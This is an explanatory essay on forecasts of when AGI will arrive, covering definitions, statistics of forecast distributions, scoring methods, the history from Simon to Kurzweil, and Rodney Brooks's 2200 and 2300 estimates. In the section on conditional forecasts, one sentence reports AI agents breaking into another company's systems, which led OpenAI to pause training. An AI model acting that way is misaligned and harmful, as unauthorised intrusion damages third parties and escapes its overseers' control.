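# Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, from Rodney Brooks's 2200 and 2300 to dates in the late 2020s

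## What a forecast of AGI says, and how it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all tasks. Researchers have published dates for its arrival since the middle of the twentieth century, and company heads, investors and professional forecasters now do so too. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. The dates vary widely. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a blog post of May 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the year 2300. *The State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly survey of AI (Benaich, 2026), comes with a list of forecasts that ends with the words "AGI 2027".

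The two men's forecasts are 273 years apart. They disagree both about how fast machines will improve and about what counts as AGI, and without their definitions nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each.

### What counts as AGI

Forecasts of AGI use four kinds of target. A system that writes software better than any human expert but cannot clear a table would count as AGI under some of them but not others.

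Brooks argues that an AI with human-level capabilities should at least be able to drive a car as well as a person does, which he regards as a very low bar. His definition of AGI covers everything a person can do, including physical tasks, so his date for AGI can't be earlier than his date for competent robots. Someone who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly will give a late date under this definition, but may give an early one under any other.

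Other forecasters require AGI to do all cognitive work but no physical work. One is the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a tested record of accurate forecasts). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean commentary on how to grade AGI forecasts, summarises the panel's definition as a system that outdoes the top tenth of professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times what the human costs. Such a system would not need to clear a table, but it would have to draft contracts, keep accounts and plan advertising campaigns as well as write code. It would not qualify if it did all of that at ten times a lawyer's fee.

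A checklist of tests avoids arguments about "all" tasks by naming a few, so the result depends on who chose them. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which an AI that only writes software cannot do. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million, which the same AI might well manage. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on another set of tasks. At the turn of 2026 Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counted at most four that any system had solved. Checklists are easy to grade, but a system can pass one without settling whether it is AGI. This problem also affects Alan Turing's test of 1950, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones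 and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions). The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but forecasters continued to place AGI in the future.

The last kind of target is the automation of AI research. Forecasters who choose it care less about the breadth of a system's abilities than about the consequences. If AI systems can build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, the remaining abilities may follow quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore gives separate dates for the automation of coding and of research at a leading AI company. The imagined system would very probably meet the coding milestone, but it might fall short on research, which requires choosing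 which experiments are worth running. Benaich calls this missing ability scientific taste and says it is what he wants to see from AI agents next.

So the same machine could meet one forecaster's definition of AGI, leave a second forecaster undecided, and clearly fail to meet Brooks's definition. Two people could agree about what every machine of the next fifty years will be able to do and still publish dates decades apart. Lee likewise argues that three forecasts from 2026, whose dates differ by up to 23 years, measure different things, so their dates should not be subtracted from one another.

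Definitions also change when forecasts are reported secondhand. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond any human, within 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) described the same scenario as a forecast that AI could plausibly surpass human cognitive performance "across a meaningful range of tasks", and called that AGI. This is a much weaker standard, and a reader could fairly argue that AI had already met it.

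### One belief, several dates

Even with the definition fixed, a single year leaves out most of what a careful forecaster believes. The full belief is a probability distribution: a share of probability for each year in which AGI might arrive. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2030 and 10% on each of 2029, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2050, 2080 and 2150. (Real distributions are smooth, but the arithmetic is the same.)

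The mode is the most likely single year, here 2030. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 2034, since the shares up to and including that year add up to half. The mean is the average of the years, each weighted by its probability:

mean = (0.2 × 2030) + 0.1 × (2029 + 2032 + 2034 + 2036 + 2040 + 2050 + 2080 + 2150) ≈ 2051

A journalist could truthfully report any of the three. The mean is the latest because the distribution has a long tail. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive very late, and late dates raise the mean in proportion to their distance. Moving the last 10% of the probability from 2150 to 2300 would raise the mean by fifteen years, to 2066, and leave the median unchanged.

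The same thing happens when somebody averages a group's answers. Brooks was one of 18 people who gave a date for a book by the writer Martin Ford. The average was about 2099, and Brooks, who had answered 2200, admitted that he might have skewed it a little. The other 17 answers average about 2093, so his raised the average by roughly six years. If he had answered 2300, as he later wished he had, the average would have risen by nearly six more. For this reason most surveys report medians, and a reader who sees a group's "average" date should check whether it is a mean or a median.

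Another problem with the mean is that a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" doesn't have one, because "never" is not a number. Surveys avoid this by asking for a conditional forecast, which holds only under a stated assumption. According to Lee, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived, and a median date of 2050 if this happens. The headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50% (only roughly, since both figures are medians over many people), and their unconditional median is later than 2050.

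Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows the work down. This became less safe to assume in 2026. Benaich records that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after its agents broke into another company's systems, and that the head of Anthropic called for slower progress across the industry. If a long pause does come, a missed date should not count against a forecaster who assumed there would be none, provided that the forecaster wrote the assumption down beforehand and said what would violate it.

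### "No earlier than" and "by"

A forecast also needs to say whether the event will happen before or after the date it gives. Brooks, who has kept a public list of dated technology predictions since 1 January 2018, does this with labels. He writes NET ("no earlier than") for a year before which the event will not happen, BY for a year by which it will, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") for anything he does not expect before 2050. Brooks explains in *Predictions Scorecard* that a NET 2019 prediction is correct if the event did not happen in 2018 or earlier.

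A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so it stays correct if the event never happens. Brooks predicted a first permanent human colony on Mars NET 2036. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he called his Mars dates "wildly optimistic" and in the same passage expected to mark them as not wrong when their years arrive. The two remarks are consistent, and they show that a correct NET prediction can be a poor guide to when something will happen.

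A BY prediction fails only if the event comes late, so a distant one is just as safe. Nobody now alive will live to see "AGI by 2300" proved wrong. A forecaster risks being wrong in either direction only by giving both a NET and a BY date. Brooks gave both, NET 2027 and BY 2031, for the first major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area to reserve it for driverless cars. He now considers the NET date safe and thinks the BY date is in grave danger.

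The same person could predict, without contradiction, that AGI will arrive "not before 2030" and "by 2060", and give 2040 as their median estimate.

### Scoring a forecast before its date

The years before 2050 provide some evidence about a forecast for 2050, but less than people tend to assume. Suppose that one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 2%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance and the second gave it 98%. The result favours the second by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If AGI does arrive by then, the result favours the first by ten to one.

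Forecasting researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In the example above, where AGI does not arrive in 2027, the forecasters score 0.04 and 0.0004. But one question cannot separate skill from luck, and AGI can arrive at most once.

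Graders therefore turn to nearer predictions by the same person or from the same method. *AI 2027* is a good subject because it gives many numerical predictions for the intervening years. Some are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They then extended the scenario's timeline to match. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and has its climax between January and December 2027, some 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those months by 0.65 moves the climax to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 they revised the pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis, which puts the climax between roughly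 August 2027 and the end of 2028.

The stretched calendar is a rule of thumb, and Lifland and Kokotajlo do not treat it as their forecast. They expect slower growth in the number of human researchers and in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Both would push the dates back before any speed-up from AI itself. The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own predictions, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that method a worse guide.

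An inaccurate starting measurement can also distort a forecast's grade. *AI 2027* estimated how much AI tools speed up programmers. After it appeared, the research organisation METR published a study in which the tools had slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project concluded that its figure for early 2025 had been too high, and that its later figures had arguably been graded too harshly because real progress had started from a lower base.

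Outsiders can also do this grading. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the main claims of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, in which he predicted AGI by 2027. It rated three claims on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Most usefully, it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Near predictions can count against late dates as much as early ones, though they help decide between two forecasters only where their answers would differ. Lee points to the panel with the median of 2050. Its experts also forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR had already measured 3.1 hours by 8 May. The panel evidently underestimated progress on this measure, which is some reason to think 2050 is too late. It is a weak reason, because somebody can misjudge the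 next eight months of coding ability and still be right that the last tenth of human work will take decades to automate.

### A forecast that nobody can score

None of these methods helps with the forecast "AGI 2027". The State of AI Report (2026) has a published rule that each of its own forecasts must contain a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Benaich's team has graded 69 of them since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The rule made it possible to grade a forecast for 2026 that required a major retailer to take more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents, and spending on advertising by such agents to reach $5 billion. Neither figure was established, so the team recorded a miss.

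The ninth and last entry in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* reads in full "AGI 2027." It sets no threshold for AGI, and Benaich's launch essay does not define the term either. The only reasoning Lee found on the explanatory page was that AI is advancing so fast that AGI should come in 2027. The deadline is also unclear, because Benaich's team usually grades its predictions in October, before the year is over.

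Readers have supplied the missing definition themselves. The Hong Kong outlet etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* says the report predicts an intelligence beyond the broad human level. Marcus has forecast that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Without a shared definition, he and Benaich could both claim at the end of 2027 to have been right, perhaps citing the same system.

Lee allows that the line may be meant more to mark an anniversary than to measure anything, and that leaving AGI undefined could be honest while nobody agrees on a definition, but the line still can't be graded. The same list has a better version of much the same idea, the prediction that within a year an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led model research given equal time and compute. Lee rates this hard to grade too, because someone must decide what counts as beating. But someone could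 at least run the contest, and the result could show that the prediction was wrong.

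## Predictions from the 1950s to 2012, and the first study of their accuracy

Some of the earliest forecasts of machine intelligence named an event and a deadline, which made them easier to grade than "AGI 2027". On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. It also predicted that computers would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

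### Simon, Good, Minsky and a poll

Simon and Newell based their ten-year forecast on a handful of working programs and the speed of research, with no measurement to connect either to the date. Until then, computers had solved problems that could be stated in numbers and worked through by a known procedure. Most decisions that managers face, such as how to word a sick-leave policy, don't fit that description. Simon and Newell believed computers could tackle these problems too by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) list their evidence. They had a program that proved theorems, and they knew of others that designed small electric motors, played fair checkers and composed in the style of Palestrina. They admitted that such successes were still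 very few.

No computer met the chess or theorem prediction by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The more serious mistake was to overestimate what a chess victory would show about intelligence. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites a history of the field on this point. According to that history, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue could play only chess, so even a win by 1967 would have been little help in predicting when AGI would arrive.

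Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It appears in his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Machines could not do all human work by either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because the same passage expects people to keep the jobs in which they have the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence seems too generous, because people could keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him.

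The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he was predicting something more demanding, a machine that far surpasses any person intellectually. He expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait he predicted had grown from twenty years to twenty-four.

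In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them, and handled abstract mathematics and ordinary-language expressions. He gave no year, but if a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this by some time between 1992 and 1997, and he was wrong.

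Minsky may not have made the most embarrassing prediction attributed to him, which makes it poor evidence of what anybody believed in 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it when he saw it in print and later called it made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers throughout his visit. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky said afterwards that he had shared a colleague's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser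 found of this is from 1981.

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field is a better guide. Michie (1973) reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% after more than fifty years. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, put the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, in *Michie and overoptimism*. This was a longer wait than almost every later survey had found. Grace concluded that researchers had not said "twenty years" every year since the 1950s.

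The median year has passed and forecasters still place AGI in the future, so more than half of the respondents expected it too early. The poll also seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected AGI in thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. Some of the caution of the time may also have been tactical. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of a meeting that Michie attended in June 1972, argues that those present said it was too early to discuss AI's effects on society partly because they feared for their funding.

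Others doubted the approach itself. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which components perform a function in groups and no single one has a simple job. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the 1960s in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser, who expected to be unimpressed by it, found it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Most early AI publications gave no view on the pace of progress, so the famous predictions come from the minority of people who wanted to make them.

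### The hardware argument

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term possibility. Muehlhauser counts only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992 in the collection he examined. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them, and all three were based on extrapolating computer power. Forecasters using this method estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, extrapolate the price of computing to find the year when a machine that powerful becomes affordable, and add time for the software. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous and used it to arrive at a date of 2029.

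To estimate the brain's power, Moravec started in 1998 from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), counted connections instead. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

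10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, and an obvious objection is that nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a machine would have to reproduce. Kurzweil replied that exponential growth makes such errors matter little to the predicted date. If computers double in power for the same price every year, a factor of 200 moves the date by less than eight years, because it amounts to fewer than eight doublings.

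The extrapolation follows a simple formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available now)

A $1,000 computer in 1999 performed very roughly a billion operations per second, so computers at that price had to become 2 × 10⁷ times faster, which takes about 24 doublings. They would reach that speed in 2023 with one doubling a year, or in 2035 with one every eighteen months. Kurzweil arrived at about 2020 because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

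Critics object that exponential trends level off. Kurzweil himself expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2020, but he thought that another technology, perhaps three-dimensional chips, would take over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a calculation that physics does not rule out a doubling every eighteen months until after 2250. The calculation does not show whether engineers can find the next technology in time, or at what cost.

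The year in which hardware matches the brain also depends on whose budget the forecaster has in mind. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2009 and a $4,000 machine to do so by 2019. The argument gives no reason why AGI should wait for the cheap machine, since a rich laboratory could try first. The fastest supercomputer of 2009 performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, less than a tenth of what Kurzweil thought necessary, and no machine passed his figure until 2013. The computing power that $4,000 bought in 2019 was hundreds of times too little at standard precision. Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s, and by his own much lower estimate of the brain's computing power, he was roughly right. Uncertainty about that power therefore also makes it hard to say whether the hardware forecasts came true.

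The argument from hardware is weakest on software. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish grind, steady work that money can buy, from insight, a new idea that nobody can schedule. A forecast based on hardware treats AGI as a matter of grind, but Armstrong and Sotala found that proponents of such forecasts often didn't explain why no new insight was needed. Kurzweil did give a reason. He argued that scientists could copy the brain's design, and he expected scans to yield working software models of the brain by the mid-2020s. That left a few years to build a machine that could pass Turing's test by 2029.

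Kurzweil's date could still turn out right, but he was mostly wrong about where the software would come from. The language models that now pass short versions of the test are neural networks, which he had named as one ingredient, but their developers trained them on enormous amounts of text and did not need a map of the brain.

Ray Kurzweil repeated his forecast of 2029 in Martin Ford's 2018 survey and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The terms require two-hour interviews, so the five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 do not settle the bet.

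Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the date. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 115 (78%) as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. Alex Knapp argued in *Forbes* in 2012 that the predictions were mostly inaccurate. Much of the disagreement is about predictions worded so loosely that a product sold in a few shops could count as a success. The predictions for 2019 are less open to dispute. Kurzweil expected life expectancy to exceed a hundred years and most computer images to be projected directly onto the retina. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong marked more than half of the 2019 predictions false. Kurzweil's successes include his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best chess players by 2000. He extrapolated from a measured trend in how well programs played, and Simon and Newell had no comparable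 trend to use.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier made the first systematic study of such forecasts. MIRI's researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-like cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

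Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of AGI's arrival. The data seemed to match their expectation. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their spread looked much the same. A common explanation for dates about twenty years away is that they make a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until the researcher has retired.

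Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suggestion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older people would also expect a shorter wait, but in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

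The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts, and this column contained exactly 62 entries. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was counted as an expert.

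Armstrong then compared the forecasters by occupation. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
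| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small (the median dates for futurists and others are each based on only six people), but their predictions do differ. AGI researchers expected success 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. This may be because they know more about the problem, or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, and the data are not enough to tell which. It is also too early to tell who is more accurate, since most of the predicted dates are still in the future. In 2025, nine years after the correction, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still repeated the claim that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable.

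The sample is also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to be bolder than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared similar groups and found that the dates given in surveys were roughly a decade later.

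### What follows for later forecasts

The earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six in AI Impacts' collection from before 1980 expected a wait shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But the data don't show that forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, or that anyone who now gives an early date is repeating Simon's mistake. Most of the other predictions were made within twenty years of one another, too short a period to show that the expected wait never shrinks, and most of Michie's respondents gave waits longer than twenty years.

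The list of failures is also one-sided, because until AGI arrives, a forecast can fail only by being too early. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date less than 22 years ahead, so the failed predictions had to be short-range, whatever the forecasters' psychology. Someone who dismisses every forecast of AGI within twenty years because all such forecasts have failed before will be right only until twenty years before AGI arrives.

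The early failures are better evidence against generalizing from a few successes. Simon, Newell and Minsky saw programs do a few things that had seemed to require intelligence and assumed that the rest would follow at a similar pace. Anyone who argues today that a model will succeed at all work because it succeeds at mathematics or programming needs a reason to think the same methods will work for the remaining tasks. This argument is stronger than it was in 1957, because one language model can now do many tasks that nobody programmed into it separately. How much stronger depends on how well the model does work unlike anything in its training, which its scores in mathematics and programming do not measure.

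## Rodney Brooks's estimates of 2200 and 2300

Rodney Brooks believes that forecasters still make Simon and Minsky's mistake of seeing a machine do one impressive thing and expecting the rest to follow soon. He has spent his working life trying to build and sell intelligent machines. Born in Australia in 1954, he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and directed its AI laboratory for ten years from 1997. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and two later robotics companies.

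His early research helps to explain the dates. A typical robot of the early 1980s built an internal model of its surroundings and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through simple layers that all ran at once. In his robot Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The approach became known as behaviour-based robotics. In a 1990 paper, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", Brooks argued that a robot's abstract reasoning has to rest on an ability to sense and act. Someone who holds this view will not be much impressed by a machine that can only reason or write. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) described the aim of AGI research as building agents that "operate much like beings in the world".

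### Three answers, 2017 to 2019

In June 2017 IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists and writers when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Brooks rewrote the question to ask when machines would be recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered, "Not in our lifetimes." He expected it to take well over 100 years, and perhaps many hundreds. He thought machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs might take 50 to 100 years.

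Adding consciousness made the milestone harder to reach than AGI as most forecasters define it, and harder to check, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. The economist Robin Hanson also gave a distant date. He told IEEE Spectrum that it would take about a century if people managed to copy human brains into computers, and two to four centuries, or until as late as about 2417, if they did not.

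The year 2200 comes from *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Ford asked each of them for the year in which human-level AI might be achieved "with a 50 percent probability", so the answers are median dates. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* reported that humanlike intelligence "may arrive by 2200", which a reader could mistake for an outer limit. Axios also reported Brooks's view that machines in 2029 would be only as smart as a mouse.

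In a May 2019 blog post, Brooks wrote that he wished he had told Ford 2300, the year he had been using in recent talks.

| When and where | Milestone | Brooks's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017, IEEE Spectrum | Machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans | Well over 100 years away, maybe many hundred | None given |
| 2018, Ford's book | Human-level AI | 2200 | 50% |
| May 2019, his blog | AGI, which must at least be able to drive | 2300 | None given |

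When a reader asked below the post how he had worked out the year 2300, Brooks replied that he chose it to illustrate "the absolute inanity of predicting dates for when we will understand intelligence". The post contains no calculation for 2200 either. The 2300 date is therefore not comparable to other people's median estimates. The belief Brooks has stated in earnest is the vaguer one from 2017, that human-level machines are well over a century away.

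### The other guesses in Ford's book

Five of Ford's 23 interviewees declined to name a year, and many said the path to AGI held an unknown number of hurdles. Of the 18 who answered, only Brooks and Ray Kurzweil let Ford publish their guesses under their names. Brooks's guess was the latest of the 18, and Kurzweil's, his usual 2029, was the earliest.

Brooks's answer raised the mean of the 18 guesses only from about 2093 to 2099. The median of all 18 was also 2093, midway between the two middle guesses of 2088 and 2098. The group as a whole expected a long wait even without his answer.

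Another group questioned in 2018 gave much earlier dates. At a conference on human-level AI, 37% of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years. Another 28% thought it would take 20 years, and only 2% thought it would never exist, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). In total, about two-thirds expected human-level AI within roughly 20 years. Only three of the 18 people in Ford's group did, guessing 2029, 2036 and 2038, according to the extract on the website of his publisher, Packt.

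The most likely explanation is that the surveys asked different kinds of people. People who attend a conference on human-level AI are presumably more likely than most to think it is near, and in Armstrong's data AGI researchers also gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Brooks looked through the conference's website and found "more large hats than cattle". Ford's group was not a random sample either. He chose people for their prominence, seven of the 23 had worked for Google or its parent company, and he called the survey very informal. He also deliberately included critics of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that was behind most of the decade's progress. According to Axios, few of his interviewees thought deep learning would reach humanlike intelligence without some new idea. Their doubts would explain many of the late guesses.

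### The argument from self-driving cars

Brooks wrote his 2019 post in response to an article about car companies backing away from their promises of driverless cars. The article quoted Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and now ran a self-driving start-up called Aurora. Urmson had once hoped that his son would never need a driving licence. Now he expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years". From this Brooks built an argument about AGI:

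1. An AGI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person does.
2. So AGI cannot arrive before machines can drive wherever people can.
3. Urmson, an enthusiast with long experience, puts such machines 30 to 50 years away, between 2049 and 2069.
4. So AGI will not arrive before then, and because driving is a very low bar, it will probably arrive later.

The step from 1 to 2 is sound. If everything that counts as AGI can also drive, the chance of AGI by any given year can't exceed the chance of a fully self-driving car by that year. Someone who gives self-driving an even chance by 2059 can give AGI at most an even chance by then. Several readers objected that cities could help driverless cars by putting beacons in the roads or linking all the cars to one control system. Brooks expected such changes but replied that they didn't affect his argument, which was about cars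 that can drive on today's roads as people do.

Whether AGI must be able to drive depends on the definition. One reader suggested that driving is a low-level reflex with little connection to reasoning. Brooks answered that a system unable to do what people can be taught to do "is not as general as a human, so it is not AGI". This is correct under his definition, but forecasters who count only cognitive work have no reason to accept it. People can also have general intelligence without being able to drive, as a blind mathematician does.

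The third premise is weaker than it looks, because Urmson may have been talking about something else. A reader collected other interviews from around the same time. In one, Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, after which the technology would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". In another, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years. Brooks accused the reader of reading something into the quotations that was not there. He said the early services would run only in limited areas, whereas Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to level 5, meaning cars that can drive on any road at any time without human help.

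Brooks was probably right about the early services. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers without a driver, but only in certain areas. The reader was still right that Urmson's words describe how long driverless cars will take to spread. Brooks's argument depends instead on when a car can first drive anywhere, which could be much earlier. Brooks himself gave a reason for the gap in 2017, when he pointed out that many of the cars people were then buying would still be on the road in 2040, which limits how soon all cars can drive themselves. If part of Urmson's 30 to 50 years is time spent waiting for old cars to wear out, that part has no bearing on AGI.

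In another reply, Brooks said he thought Urmson was too optimistic about level 5, so his own estimate for self-driving was later than the one he used in his argument. His view may be reasonable, but it changes the basis of his argument. Urmson's date was persuasive because Urmson had every reason to hope for an earlier one, and Brooks's own estimate doesn't have that support.

Someone convinced that AGI will arrive in 2029 can reverse the argument and conclude that, since AGI must be able to drive, cars will drive themselves by 2029 and Urmson is wrong. Which argument is stronger depends on which forecast has better evidence. In 2019 that was Urmson's, since he had worked on driverless cars for more than a decade and nobody had comparable experience of AGI. But he was presumably judging how fast engineers could improve existing self-driving systems. If another branch of AI produced a general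 learning system that learned to drive as a teenager does, his estimate and the limit Brooks drew from it would both be wrong.

### From 2069 to 2300

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that AGI will come after 2049 or 2069. This contradicts Kurzweil and most of the people surveyed at the conference. Brooks went further and called the experts in Ford's book "on average wildly optimistic". That does not follow, because their average of 2099 is thirty years after Urmson's latest date, 2069. Urmson's latest date is also 231 years before Brooks's estimate of 2300.

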